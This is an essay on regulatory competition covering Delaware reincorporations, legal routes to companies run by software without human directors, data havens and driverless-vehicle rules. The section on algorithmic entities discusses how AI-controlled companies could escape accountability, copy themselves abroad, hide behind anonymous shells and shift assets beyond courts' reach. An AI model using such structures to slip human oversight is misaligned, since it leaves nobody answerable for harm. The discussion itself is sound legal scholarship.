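Roblox's founder held 61 per cent of the votes. Assuming he voted for the move, other shareholders cast at most 9 of their 39 percentage points in favour. At Dream Finders Homes, other shareholders cast at most 2 of their 16 percentage points in favour. Coinbase did not hold a vote at a meeting because holders of enough shares had approved the move in writing. These cases fit Bebchuk's argument, since a founder with most of the votes can choose a law that other investors have not endorsed.

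Companies without a dominant shareholder had to persuade their investors. Simon Property Group and FirstCash succeeded narrowly. Archer Aviation, an aircraft maker, failed in June 2026, when only 31 per cent voted for its move to Texas. ExxonMobil won 71 per cent, although both leading firms that advise investors on voting opposed the move. Investors in such companies can refuse a law they dislike, as Winter expected, but many evidently did not dislike Texas law enough to refuse it.

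Companies with significant or controlling shareholders made a disproportionate share of reincorporation proposals in the 2025 season, 55 per cent according to Glass Lewis' *The State of US Reincorporation in 2025* (2025). The report concluded that fears of a mass departure had been exaggerated.

### Loss or fear of loss

Delaware's direct losses were tiny. The state charges even its largest companies no more than $250,000 a year in franchise tax, so the 33 departures together cost it at most $8.25 million a year. DEFAC (2026), the council that forecasts the state's finances, expected revenue of $7.0 billion for the year to June 2026. The departures, which took place over two and a half years, therefore cost at most about 0.1 per cent of annual revenue. Franchise tax receipts were still rising, by $13.6 million that year.

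Shortly before SB 21 appeared, the state's leaders told Spotlight Delaware (2025) that they were not particularly worried about losing a handful of companies, even famous ones. The prospect of many more departures changed that. WHYY reports that lawmakers began drafting the bill after Meta, Dropbox and the investment firm Pershing Square had openly discussed leaving. Semafor's *MAGA offers corporations cover to flee Delaware* adds that a few corporate lawyers had told legislators that Walmart might leave too, though nobody knew how serious the threat was.

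Meta had still not moved by July 2026, since it does not top Analysis Group's list of the largest departures, as it would have if it had left. Delaware therefore changed its law mainly because it feared departures that had not happened, although Tesla's had made the threat believable. Krista Griffith, who sponsored the bill in the House, opposed an amendment that would have let each company decide whether to adopt the new rules, saying "Our goal is to have companies stay here, not leave here". Meyer said the aim was clarity and a fair balance between shareholders and boards, and some legislators may have thought the courts had gone too far, whether or not companies left.

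It is hard to say whether the concession worked. Delaware's secretary of state, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, credits SB 21 and the state's marketing with calming companies (Spotlight Delaware, 2026), but promoting Delaware is part of her job. Departures became more frequent after the law passed. Meta may have stayed because of the new law, or it may never have intended to leave.

### Why a few departures matter to Delaware

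DEFAC forecasts that Delaware will collect $1.89 billion after refunds from taxes on corporations, partnerships and limited liability companies. That is 27 per cent of the state's revenue, or about $1,800 for each resident. Filing fees bring the share to around 30 per cent. The money helps Delaware do without a sales tax, so a serious decline would force the state to raise taxes on its voters or cut services.

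Delaware would lose just 1 per cent of its state revenue if about 280 companies paying the maximum left. The larger danger is that new companies stop coming. Much of Delaware's appeal is that so many companies already use it. Lawyers know its cases, and the standard documents of venture capital investors are written for its law. If prominent companies leave, lawyers may begin to recommend other states, and the lost registrations would be much harder to count than departures.

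Such a decline would also take time to appear in the accounts. Rick Geisenberger, a former state finance secretary, called the franchise tax a lagging indicator in a comment attached to DEFAC's *Minutes of the Delaware Economic & Financial Advisory Council* (2026). He said that two years of almost flat receipts during a strong stock market were "totally unprecedented". If a government waits for clear evidence of losses, reversing its law may no longer bring companies back, as New Jersey found.

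Giving way was also cheap for Delaware. Most shareholders of Delaware companies live elsewhere and cannot vote in its elections.

Delaware's dependence on fees can also reassure companies. Newsday's *Texas going blue portends big changes in corporate power* (2026) cites Romano's 1985 argument that a state that depends on charter fees is unlikely to turn against the companies that pay them. Texas doesn't depend on such fees. Its income from incorporations is too small to have its own line in the state accounts. In November 2026 Texas voters replaced all three judges on the appeals court that hears business cases, and elected a Democratic governor who will choose the business court's judges in 2028. Companies that moved to Texas for its Republican government's approach to business may see its courts change sooner than they expected.

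## Could a company escape a rule that its directors be human?

A company that wanted software on its board could look for a place that allows it, incorporate there and keep doing business where it always had. But it may not need to move. Although Delaware requires directors to be natural persons, it also offers kinds of company that have no directors, as do many other places.

### What different company laws require

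Delaware's corporation statute lets a company's founding document replace the board with some other arrangement. In *Algorithmic Entities*, the American law professor Lynn LoPucki (2018) describes testing how far this goes. LoPucki set up BA 230 Corporation with a clause saying that it would have no board and that another company, BA 230 LLC, would manage it. Delaware granted the charter. LoPucki then filed the annual tax report for 2016 without naming a director, although the statute calls for at least one name. The state accepted the payment, and in August 2017 its website still showed the company in good standing.

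This shows that Delaware's filing system does not check for a human director. A judge might take a different view if somebody sued, although several other scholars also read the statute as making the board optional. More than half the states base their law on a model act under which shareholders can agree to do without a board. A sole shareholder can decide this, and that shareholder can be another company.

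A limited liability company (LLC) is even more flexible. Its owners, called members, write most of its rules in a private contract, the operating agreement. Members and managers can both be other companies, so an LLC doesn't need a human manager.

LoPucki also compared eight jurisdictions outside the United States, choosing in each the common type of company that was easiest to put under software control. The table gives the law as of 2018.

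| Type of company | Human being required | Who can see the owners' names |
|---|---|---|
| Cayman Islands LLC | None | Nobody |
| Ras Al Khaimah (UAE) offshore company | None | The public |
| United Kingdom company | One director | The public |
| Chinese LLC | One director and one supervisor | The government (founders only) |
| German GmbH | One director | The public |
| Japanese LLC | One representative | The government |
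| Indian limited liability partnership | Two designated partners | The government |
| Swiss LLC | One managing director | The public |

Six of the eight require a human in some role, but often one with little control. India's designated partners have to file documents and answer for penalties. A British company could appoint two other companies as directors, and they could outvote the human one. According to LoPucki, only Switzerland and China seem to require a person who exercises real control. Swiss managing directors have duties they cannot transfer, and a Chinese supervisor serves a three-year term and checks on the directors.

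Where the law requires a human director, a company can hire a nominee, who lends their name for a fee and does as the owner instructs. Two nominees each held more than 4,000 directorships. The law almost everywhere obliges directors to use their own judgement, but LoPucki cites a good deal of evidence that nominees ignore this duty. A company run by software could therefore comply on paper in most countries by paying a person to make its decisions in name only.

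### Bayern's construction

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, has gone further and argued that an American company can exist with no people in it at all. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, sets out the method:

1. A founder creates an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder adopts an operating agreement under which the company acts as a particular software system decides.
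3. The founder transfers to the company the equipment that the software runs on and any rights in the software.
4. The founder resigns, which leaves the company without members.

The software has no legal rights, but the company can own property, sign contracts and go to court, and the operating agreement gives the software's output legal effect. The software can be simple. In one of Bayern's examples, it runs a chain of vending machines and pays people to install and fill them. But the software would need some way to hire a lawyer, or the company would lose every lawsuit by default.

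The fourth step is the doubtful one. Under a model act that more than twenty states follow, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without a member, and New York allows 180 days. Bayern (2019) argues in *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law* that these are only default periods, which the operating agreement can change. Matthew Scherer, a lawyer who has written several replies, thinks the courts would not accept this. He notes that New York's act defines an LLC as an organization "of one or more persons". Bayern answers that the definition applies only "unless the context otherwise requires", and that another section of the same act expressly lets an LLC continue for a time with no members.

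LoPucki also has doubts about the memberless company, but accepts a variant that avoids the problem. The founder creates two LLCs, makes each the sole member of the other, and resigns from both. Each company then has a member, so the 90-day period never starts.

Bayern has another version that keeps human members but makes them powerless. The founder pays 1,000 strangers a small sum to become members, under an agreement that nobody can change without the consent of 990 of them. The founder also pays twenty of them extra to promise to vote against everything. At most 980 members could then agree to a change, so the software stays in charge.

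Bayern's argument requires only that one state's courts accept one of these methods, because other states would apply that state's law to the company's management under the internal affairs doctrine.

### Why LoPucki thinks a ban would fail

LoPucki agrees that software can control a company, and finds this alarming. If no human controls the company, there is nobody to imprison or for friends to talk out of a crime. The software can also set up copies of the company in other countries. LoPucki expects such companies to do best in crime, where having no human controller helps most.

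A legislature trying to prevent this would have to address many kinds of company at once. If it closed the LLC to software, founders could use corporations or partnerships, or go to another of the hundreds of governments that sell charters. Existing companies could leave by selling their assets to a new company abroad, merging with one, or converting into a foreign company. Six of the eight jurisdictions allowed at least one of these routes in both directions, while China and Japan allowed none. Most companies that leave Delaware have to persuade their shareholders first, but a company both owned and managed by software would not have to persuade anyone.

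A government would also have trouble finding the companies it had banned. LoPucki relies on experiments led by the political scientist J. C. Sharman. The researchers sent 7,462 requests for anonymous companies to 3,773 firms that set up companies for clients in 181 countries. Almost half did not ask for proper identification, and 22 per cent asked for no identity documents at all. In an earlier test, Sharman obtained a Nevada corporation whose founding papers did not mention him. He then opened an account for it at one of the five largest American banks, using a scan of a driving licence with an old address.

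These experiments tested whether a person could hide behind a company, and in each case a person sent the emails. They support LoPucki's argument indirectly, because a government that cannot find out who controls a company also cannot find out whether any human does.

The last part of the argument is that states compete to charter companies. In 2015 Bayern wrote that legislatures that disliked his construction could "easily amend" their LLC acts. LoPucki replied that they would be reluctant to make the charters they sell less attractive, and that if one did, founders would form their companies elsewhere. Bayern's 2019 essays seem to differ on how easily legislatures could act. The longer one accepts that they could repeal the statutes if they had the will, while the shorter one says that only "a fundamental overhaul of business law" would prevent companies run by software. The two statements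 are compatible if the first is about a single state's own companies and the second is about companies formed anywhere.

But LoPucki's conclusion depends on governments continuing to admit companies from elsewhere with few questions. LoPucki concedes that an American state may exclude out-of-state companies, or set conditions for them, so long as it does not interfere with commerce between states. States have seldom wanted to, but they might if companies without human controllers began to cause serious harm. Excluding or restricting those companies would be easier than persuading every other government to change its company law.

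### The ownership law that Congress passed

LoPucki thought the best way to detect these companies was to make every company name its beneficial owners, the humans who ultimately own or control it. A company controlled by software would then have to admit that it had none or commit fraud by inventing some. Congress had been considering such a law for nearly a decade, and LoPucki cited an estimate that the 2016 version had a 1 per cent chance of passing.

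The law passed anyway, as the Corporate Transparency Act of 2021. It initially required a large share of American businesses to report their owners, officers and anyone else who controlled them to FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crimes unit, according to Leddy's *Domestic entities off the hook for beneficial ownership reporting under final rule*. The law's supporters hoped to expose shell companies used for crimes such as money laundering.

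The Treasury then lifted most of the reporting requirement Congress had enacted. An interim rule in March 2025 exempted companies formed in the United States. In August 2026 the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* announced that the exemption was permanent and that FinCEN would delete what Americans had already reported. The final rule took effect on 14 August, according to *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons* by Bisanz, Resnikoff and colleagues. Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* explains that only certain foreign companies registered to do business in the country still have to report, and they can leave out their American owners. The Act itself remains law, and Butler Snow's *FinCEN Finalizes Changes to the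 Corporate Transparency Act* warns that American companies' reporting obligations may not be over.

So LoPucki was too pessimistic about Congress, but American companies now have about as little to disclose to the federal government as they did in 2018. The episode still isn't good evidence for charter competition, because a federal agency withdrew the requirement and presented the change as relief for small businesses. If competition between states had been the main force, the pressure would probably have shown up in state legislatures, and a federal law avoids that pressure.

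### Bans in Idaho and Utah, and a trial in Delaware

Liebman (2026), in *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, reports that Idaho and Utah have barred their courts, agencies and lawmakers from recognizing AI, animals, nature or inanimate objects as legal persons. Liebman describes these laws as a reaction to campaigns for personhood rights and expects similar debates elsewhere.

The Idaho and Utah laws count somewhat against LoPucki's view that charter competition makes restrictions impossible. But neither state depends on charter revenue as Delaware does, so they risked little. The bans may also not cover Bayern's construction at all. In his scheme the legal person is the company, which both states recognize like any other, and the company's contract only tells it to follow the software.

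Delaware is moving the other way, though slowly. The Delaware General Assembly's *HJR 7* (2025), adopted that summer, directed the state's AI commission to design a regulatory sandbox for agentic AI, meaning AI that takes actions by itself. A sandbox is a supervised trial of something that the ordinary rules might not allow. Senator Stephanie Hansen, a supporter, told Delaware News that testing such systems in corporate governance would put Delaware "ahead of other states". Krista Griffith, the resolution's main sponsor in the House, had also sponsored Senate Bill 21 there a few months earlier.

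Delaware's secretary of state, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, has asked the state's Artificial Intelligence Commission whether an AI tool should be able to form an LLC. According to GovTech, she thought "human touches" in the state's current rules probably prevented it. Bayern's method avoids this obstacle by starting with a human founder. At the end of 2025, the commission was still working towards a draft framework (Delaware Artificial Intelligence Commission, 2025).

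Hansen's remark is the clearest sign so far that a government sees AI in company management as something to compete over. But Delaware has only proposed a trial, which could end with the natural-person rule intact. Vermont went a little further some years ago by authorizing a type of LLC that blockchain software may govern "in whole or in part". Bayern takes this as a sign of where American company law is heading. In Europe, Brensing (2026), who argues for structured cooperation between people and AI systems, mentions a pilot, still under development, with EU limited companies.

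### AI systems in the boardroom

A few organizations have already given AI systems a place at board meetings. Abu Dhabi's International Holding Company made a system called Aiden Insight a non-voting board observer in 2024. Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, announced in October 2025 that a system called SKAI would have a vote on its board.

Both boards kept their human directors. An observer needs no legal status, since a board can consult any software it likes. A vote is more significant, but SKAI votes alongside people. The Kazakh state also owns the fund and writes the law that governs it, so in appointing SKAI a government was deciding how to run its own property. The appointment would be evidence of competition if Kazakhstan offered the same arrangement to foreign private companies.

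### Human owners, AI managers

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes a new kind of company, the algorithmic corporation or "A-corp", for AI systems to run. The law would require its owners to be identifiable humans. This is nearly the opposite of LoPucki's proposal, which would prohibit software from controlling companies.

The A-corp proposal starts from the premise that AI agents are hard to tell apart. A single request might start dozens of copies of several companies' models, and some copies might no longer exist by the time any harm is discovered. An A-corp would have a secure digital certificate, and only acts done with the certificate would legally count as the company's. The owners would give the certificate to an AI manager, which could pass limited permissions to other AI systems. A court could then trace any certified act to the company and then to its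 owners, who might be liable if they could reasonably have prevented the harm.

Arbel and colleagues also want the law to influence the AI systems directly. An AI system needs money and computing power to pursue any goal, and in an A-corp the company would own both. A fine would leave the system with fewer resources, so a competent AI manager would try to avoid one. LoPucki thinks this deterrent would be weak, because software that can copy itself into a second company loses only what the first one held. The strength of the deterrent depends largely on whether an AI system could move its assets out of the company before a court reached them.

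The A-corp would drop the requirement that humans make management decisions but keep a human answerable as owner. This works only if the government knows who the owners are. LoPucki's ban depends on the same information. The federal government has not required American companies to report it since March 2025.

### Has any company moved?

LoPucki's argument relies on companies being able to migrate, but the article gives no example of one that moved to avoid having a human director. The recent departures from Delaware are not examples either. LoPucki notes that artificial entities cannot sit on boards anywhere in the United States. A company that moves from Delaware to Texas or Nevada therefore gets a different law on shareholder lawsuits but the same basic rule about who can be a director.

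Cost is probably the main reason a company would want to escape the rule. Large American companies paid their directors a median of $260,000 a year, according to a 2016 survey that LoPucki cites. At that rate, a board of ten costs $2.6 million a year, less than 0.03 per cent of the value of a $10 billion company. A small company can make do with one director, who may be its owner.

Human directors need not slow a company down, either. Delaware law requires only that a company's business be managed "by or under the direction of" its board, and boards of large companies typically meet four to eight times a year. Between meetings, the directors could leave many decisions to software. A public company that got rid of its human directors would save very little and, according to LoPucki, might find it difficult or impossible to sell its shares.

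Founders who want nobody to be responsible have the most to gain from avoiding human directors. LoPucki suggests that a founder who gives software a general goal, such as making money, and then surrenders control may be hard to convict of a crime the software later commits. Someone with that motive would choose an anonymous company and not announce it. The lack of known cases is therefore good evidence that large companies are not moving to avoid human directors, but weak evidence about small, anonymous ones.

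## What became of data havens?

A data haven is a place that offers to store or process data free of other countries' rules. If looser rules were going to draw any activity away and force other countries to loosen theirs, it would probably be this one, because a file can cross a border in seconds without a crew or shareholder vote. People have been predicting data havens since the 1970s.

### The fear of the 1970s

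Sweden passed the first national data protection law in 1973. It controlled how organizations handled personal information and let a new authority, the Data Inspection Board, stop them from sending it abroad. Other European countries were preparing similar laws as computer networks began to link them, and officials worried that firms would keep their files wherever the law was weakest. The earliest use of "data haven" that Grimmelmann found for *Sealand, HavenCo, and the Rule of Law* (2012) is in a 1976 American government report. Two years later, a British consultant published a spoof plan for a data-storage business modelled on Swiss banking and predicted that small countries would be willing hosts.

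In September 1977 the OECD, an organization of 24 mostly rich countries, brought about 250 people to Vienna to discuss the problem. According to EDP Analyzer's *The Debate on Trans-Border Data Flows* (1978), some expected protection to fall to the lowest level any country offered, and thought that certain countries would deliberately write permissive laws to attract business. But they had very few facts. When a session chairman asked whether anyone knew of a newly discovered abuse, nobody did. A study had found that several thousand Swedish companies did their financial processing on computers abroad, but they were renting computer time and may have gone abroad just for the service.

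The lack of evidence is not very reassuring, because nobody could make firms answer questions. Jan Freese, the head of Sweden's Data Inspection Board, described sending about 400 requests for information to organizations in each of two neighbouring countries. Fewer than 20 in each replied. Grimmelmann cites one definite case, an association of German detective agencies that decided to move its database to Luxembourg. Any advantage was probably brief, since Luxembourg had a data protection law by 1979.

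Governments mostly reacted by restricting exports of data. Siemens wanted to store all its employees' records in West Germany, but Swedish unions objected because Germany had no privacy law in force, and Sweden's Data Inspection Board refused permission. The board also objected when *Reader's Digest* kept a list of nearly every Swedish household at a processing centre abroad. It proposed a central Swedish list that companies could rent instead, and the magazine's manager in Sweden accused the board of self-interest.

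Many Americans shared that suspicion. Grossman (1982), in *Transborder Data Flow*, accepted that Europeans were genuinely concerned about privacy but also saw nationalistic motives, especially in laws that protected data about companies as well as people. The United States sold more than $12 billion of computer and communications equipment abroad each year, and European governments wanted their own industries to catch up. If Grossman was right, governments were competing for computing business by tightening their rules.

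### A common minimum

Export controls could stop firms from using data havens, but they also hindered banks, airlines and anyone else with customers in several countries. Two international agreements were meant to make the controls unnecessary.

The OECD's *Guidelines Governing the Protection of Privacy and Transborder Flows of Personal Data* (1980), which were not binding, set out basic principles such as collecting data fairly, keeping it accurate and letting people see what an organization holds about them. Members were not to block data going to one another unless the receiving country did not yet substantially follow the guidelines or sending the data on would get round the home country's law. According to the accompanying memorandum, countries have a common interest in preventing the creation of places where firms can easily escape national rules.

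Convention 108 of the Council of Europe, an organization of European states separate from the European Union, binds every country that ratifies it. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to the Convention for the Protection of Individuals* (1981) names data havens as one of the concerns behind the convention and describes two designs that the drafters considered. The first would have required each country to ban processing on its territory that broke the law of the country where the person whose data was processed lived. A computer centre in Luxembourg would have had to follow Swedish law for residents of Sweden and German law for residents of Germany. The drafters thought this impractical, and it conflicted with their view that everyone should have basically the same rights. They chose the second design, in which all parties adopt a common minimum standard and data moves between them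 without special controls.

This gave governments a reason to pass data protection laws, since a country without one risked being cut off from its neighbours' data. About a third of OECD members had privacy laws when the guidelines appeared, and thirty years later nearly all did. The agreements weren't the only cause, because several countries were already preparing bills. But over those decades the law became stricter in most of the countries supposedly at risk of a race to the bottom.

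### HavenCo

The best-known attempt to run a data haven as a business began in 2000, when American entrepreneurs put servers on Sealand, a wartime anti-aircraft platform seven miles off the English coast. Roy Bates, a former pirate radio broadcaster, had occupied the platform in the 1960s and declared it a principality. Britain and the United States did not recognize it. One of the entrepreneurs, Sean Hastings, had already tried running a data haven in Anguilla, but gambling and pornography were illegal there and a court could close the company.

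HavenCo offered to host almost anything except spam, hacking, child pornography and the laundering of drug money. It expected its typical customer to be a company that wanted to keep records out of reach of a subpoena. Its founders predicted that annual revenue could reach $65 million by the end of the third year.

In fact it had about ten customers, most of them gambling websites. The cheapest plan cost $750 a month, so ten customers on that plan would have paid $90,000 a year. Even if each had paid ten times as much, annual revenue would have been under $1 million.

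The service was also poor. HavenCo had a two-month outage when its cable provider went bankrupt in the dot-com crash, and the satellite link that replaced the cable was about as fast as a good home connection. In 2002 an entrepreneur asked to stream films from Sealand. The Bates family refused, fearing that the United States would put pressure on Britain, and Britain on Sealand. Ryan Lackey, the founder who had been running the servers, decided to leave, and Sealand took over the company that November.

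Lackey said the family broke the takeover agreement within days, kept his computers and did not pay him. He called this nationalization. Michael Bates, Roy's son, disputes this and says he too put a lot of work into HavenCo for almost no return. Lackey could have sued abroad, but a foreign court would first have had to decide whether Sealand was a country, and he expected it to rule that it was not. The new management banned copyright infringement and other content that most hosting companies would also refuse. HavenCo's website was offline by 2008.

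Grimmelmann concludes that HavenCo failed from too little law rather than too much. It had gone to Sealand to get away from governments, so it had no independent court to turn to when it fell out with Sealand's own government. The law professors Jack Goldsmith and Tim Wu, writing earlier, put more weight on governments' power over the banks and other businesses that a data haven needs. The two explanations are compatible. Much of the story of the collapse comes from Lackey, who had lost money. A better-run company might also have lasted longer.

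### Why so few customers came

But better management would not have solved the shortage of customers. A company that stored its email on Sealand still had offices and managers in ordinary countries. A court there could order the managers to produce the email and jail them for contempt if they refused. To benefit from Sealand's law, the company would have had to move there along with its data, and the platform, at 120 feet by 50, had little room for companies.

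Gambling sites came closest to being the customers HavenCo wanted, but they needed to take payments, and they had to set up a company in each country where they did so. They then usually rented servers there too. Lackey later said, "Sovereignty alone has little value without commercial support from banks, etc."

Sealand also faced competition from ordinary countries. HavenCo's one publicly confirmed client, the Tibetan government in exile, later used a host in Arkansas, where American free-speech law protected it well enough. Gambling sites used European servers and sites with hate speech used American ones, in each case because the law was more permissive than across the Atlantic. So differences in law influenced where websites were hosted, but the business went to large countries with cheap and reliable connections. Lackey estimated that hosting on Sealand cost ten times as much as on land.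 Professional criminals could instead rent a server with a stolen credit card or hijack other people's computers.

### European law follows the customer

HavenCo assumed that a server's location determined whose law applied. The European Union's 1995 data protection directive was partly based on the same assumption, since it focused on data leaving the Union and barred most transfers to countries without adequate protection.

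The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is harder to avoid than the directive it replaced in 2018. It applies to firms established in the Union wherever they process data. It also applies to firms elsewhere if they offer goods or services to people in the Union or monitor their behaviour there. A lender on a Caribbean island that advertises loans in Portugal must therefore follow the GDPR when it handles applications from Portugal, even if it has no computers in Europe.

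The limits on transfers are a second safeguard. A firm can send personal data to a country whose protection the European Commission has judged adequate. To send it elsewhere, the firm usually needs a contract that makes the recipient follow European standards. The Swedish Authority for Privacy Protection's *Transfer of personal data to a third country* describes the standard clauses that the Commission adopted for such contracts in 2021, and the binding rules that a multinational group can adopt for its own companies once a regulator approves them. Many of the obligations therefore still apply after data leaves Europe.

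Collecting a fine from a firm with nothing in Europe is much harder. Several European regulators have fined Clearview AI, an American facial-recognition company with no office in the EU, and have struggled to make it pay. Regulators can most easily collect fines from firms with European staff, bank accounts or advertisers, which include nearly all the largest firms.

*Do Privacy Laws Affect the Location Decisions of Internet Firms* (Rochelandet and Tai, 2012) found that, before the GDPR, stricter privacy laws led internet firms to locate in less strict countries. Taxes and the presence of other technology firms also affect location, so it is hard to isolate the effect of privacy law, but the finding is still evidence for the third step in the feared sequence, in which activity moves. Since 2018, a firm that moved for this reason would have gained less, because the GDPR would still cover its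 dealings with people in the Union.

### How far the law spread

Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism*, explains that in the Brussels effect, as the legal scholar Anu Bradford describes it, other governments may copy European law, or companies may apply the European standard everywhere, as Apple did with USB-C chargers. The second happens only when producers cannot divert their business away from the European market and would find it difficult or expensive to treat that market separately.

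Data protection is the best-known digital example. The GDPR influenced California's 2018 privacy act and Brazil's data protection law, and Bradford argues that countries adopted similar standards partly to keep data flowing to and from Europe. Convention 108 created the same incentive, but with a much smaller market behind it.

The evidence on companies is weaker. According to a ProMarket article about the study *The Missing "California Effect" in Data Privacy Law*, there has been very little empirical research on whether companies extend strict rules worldwide. Google and Facebook introduced privacy policies that seemed to follow the GDPR everywhere, but the article describes them as "outliers, not the norm." Many online services can evidently treat Europeans differently from everyone else.

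A copied statute may also have little effect if the government does not enforce it. A country could pass a close translation of the GDPR, then give its regulator four employees and no inspection powers. The European Union looks beyond the text when it decides whether another country's protection is adequate, and its Court of Justice struck down two Commission-approved arrangements for sending data to the United States, in 2015 and 2020. But these checks protect data from Europe and do much less for a Brazilian whose data never leaves Brazil.

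### A lenient regulator inside the market

A firm can also keep its European customers and look for a lenient regulator within the EU. National regulators enforce the GDPR, and when a case affects people in several countries, the regulator in the country of the firm's main European establishment usually leads. This spares companies 27 separate investigations. It also makes Ireland's Data Protection Commission the lead regulator for Meta, Google, Apple, TikTok and many others, because their European headquarters are there.

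The Tax Justice Network, a campaign group, immediately warned that platforms would shop for the friendliest supervisor and that countries would "try to outdo each other in laxity", echoing Brandeis. Lancieri and colleagues assert that technology companies captured the Irish regulator to prevent enforcement, but their article offers no evidence. In 2021 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties calculated that Ireland had left 98 per cent of its major cross-border cases unresolved.

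The Irish regulator rejected the accusation and said, citing its own published figures, that it had concluded about two-thirds of the cross-border complaints it had led since 2018. The two counts differ partly because many complaints are settled without a formal decision. The regulator also pointed to its fines, which by its count made up two-thirds of the European total in 2022. By the end of 2025 it had announced fines of about €4 billion, more than any other regulator in the Union.

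But some of the largest fines were that large only because other countries' regulators insisted. These regulators can object to the lead regulator's draft decision. If the dispute continues, the European Data Protection Board, which includes all the national regulators, makes a binding ruling. The table compares Ireland's first proposal with the final fine in four cases.

| Case | Ireland's proposal | Final fine |
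|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp, transparency, 2021 | €30m–€50m | €225m |
| Facebook, legal basis for advertising, 2023 | €28m–€36m | €210m |
| Instagram, legal basis for advertising, 2023 | €18m–€23m | €180m |
| Meta, transfers to the United States, 2023 | No fine | €1.2bn |

These cases show that Ireland was more lenient than its counterparts wanted, but not why. The regulator may have been captured by the companies it regulates, or it may have been cautious because they were likely to appeal and it had to defend its decisions in Irish courts. In the Meta transfers case, it did propose ordering the company to suspend the transfers, which might have cost Meta more than the fine. The gap between Ireland and other regulators may also have narrowed. In 2025 Ireland fined TikTok €530 million over transfers to China, and no other regulator had objected to the draft decision. Even so, companies don't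 have to pay a fine while an appeal is pending, and by 2025 Ireland had collected only a small fraction of the fines it had imposed.

Lenient enforcement probably did not bring the companies to Ireland either. Most of the big American ones had set up there years before the GDPR, attracted by low corporate tax and an English-speaking workforce. But Ireland had a lot to lose if they left, and a regulator can go easy on important local employers without being told to.

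The European Union has since changed the procedure. From April 2027, a regulation adopted in November 2025 will generally give lead regulators 12 to 15 months to produce a draft decision, with extensions for complex cases, and will make them share their view of the main issues with other regulators earlier. Ireland will still lead the same cases, but will find it harder to leave them undecided. The Union went further with the Digital Services Act, its 2022 law on online platforms, which gives the Commission the main responsibility for supervising the largest platforms.

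### An island that offers decisions without human review

Suppose a small island invited lenders to let software decide every application, with no human review even on appeal. A lender with Portuguese customers would gain nothing by moving its computers there, because the GDPR's right to human intervention would still protect those customers. If it moved all its staff and assets too, it might be able to ignore a Portuguese regulator. But it would still need Portuguese banks to collect repayments and Portuguese courts to pursue people who stopped paying, so it would depend on local institutions even more than a gambling site does.

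Lenders can already leave out the human reviewer if their customers live in countries with no right to human review, or with a copied law that nobody enforces. They would have little reason to pay the island for permission. The island's best prospects would be firms whose home country requires human review only for decisions made on its own territory and accepts decisions made elsewhere. Sweden closed a gap like this in the 1970s by controlling data exports.

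A member state of the European Union could offer firms more than the island could, without repealing any law. Its regulator might accept a clerk who approves 400 refusals an hour as a human reviewer. Regulators in other member states could object to a draft decision, but the lead regulator would first have to investigate, and they might wait years for a draft. Under the platform work directive, data protection authorities enforce the rules on automated decisions through the same GDPR procedures. If a platform closes a Lisbon courier's account without a real human decision, the regulator leading the case may therefore be in another country, where the platform has its headquarters.

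## What happened where human drivers, notaries and prescribers became optional?

When governments relaxed rules to attract ships, companies and data, those rules seldom concerned whether a human did the work. Some American states have recently relaxed requirements for human involvement. Several let taxis and trucks run without a driver, most now let a notary witness a signature by video, and Utah is letting software renew prescriptions. Other states kept their old rules for a while, so we can check whether they lost activity as a result and whether that led them to relax their rules too.

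### Uber's cars go to Arizona

From 2014 California let companies test self-driving cars if they had a trained driver on board and a permit from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). In December 2016 Uber began testing in San Francisco without a permit. The DMV revoked the registration of 16 cars, and the next day Uber put them on trucks bound for Arizona, which required no special permit (Somerville and Sage, 2016, *Uber takes self-driving cars to Arizona after California demands permit*). Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, welcomed the company and complained that California "puts the brakes on innovation and change" (quoted in Automotive Fleet).

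Uber moved its testing from California to Arizona very quickly, but not to escape a requirement for human decision-makers. It had planned to keep two people in the front seats, according to CNNMoney's *Uber to test self-driving cars in Arizona after California roadblock* (2016). It objected to applying for a California permit, but obtained one in March 2017 and resumed testing there. A year later, one of its test cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, with a safety driver at the wheel, and Arizona Governor Doug Ducey suspended Uber's testing in the state.

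In December 2015, California's DMV proposed that every self-driving car should carry a licensed driver, and Google objected. A revised draft had dropped the requirement by the end of September 2016, almost three months before Uber moved its cars to Arizona. The state's rules for cars without drivers took effect on 2 April 2018, about fifteen months after Uber left. The industry's wishes may well have influenced the DMV, but Uber's departure cannot explain why the earlier draft dropped the requirement.

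California does not seem to have lost much business either. The California Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for a hearing, records more than 9 million test miles in the state in the year to November 2025, nearly half of them with nobody driving. It also lists 1,352 crash reports to the federal government from California, 435 from Arizona and 237 from Texas, which are a rough guide to where these vehicles operate. Crowded streets produce more crashes per mile, so the counts probably exaggerate California's lead. A company can move its testing to Phoenix, but it has to drive in San Francisco to sell rides there.

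### Trucks wait in Texas

California's 2018 rules excluded vehicles over 10,000 pounds, so companies could not test an automated truck on the state's roads even with a driver in the cab. This was stricter than requiring a human driver. Texas had allowed driverless vehicles by statute since 2017. By 2025 manufacturers were testing trucks in Texas, Arizona and Arkansas (Carrier Management, 2025). Two of them began driverless operations in Texas that year, Kodiak in January and Aurora in May, according to The Next Web's *California’s first self-driving trucks are on the road* (2026).

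FleetOwner's *Newsom vetoes California's anti-autonomous truck bill* says that California's political atmosphere pushed companies such as Kodiak to do most of their testing in Texas. The state's ban on autonomous trucks must have mattered, because it kept the companies from testing there. But Texas would probably have drawn some of this work anyway, because it has a lot of freight and long, straight highways. The companies also kept some operations in California, such as Kodiak's office in Mountain View.

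Removing the driver could save a truck's owner much more than a wage, because the truck could run for longer each day. Federal rules allow a trucker to drive for 11 hours within a 14-hour shift. FleetOwner notes that an automated truck could run for closer to 24 hours a day. If it ran for 20, it would cover around 80 per cent more ground than a truck with one driver, and its owner would need fewer trucks to move the same freight.

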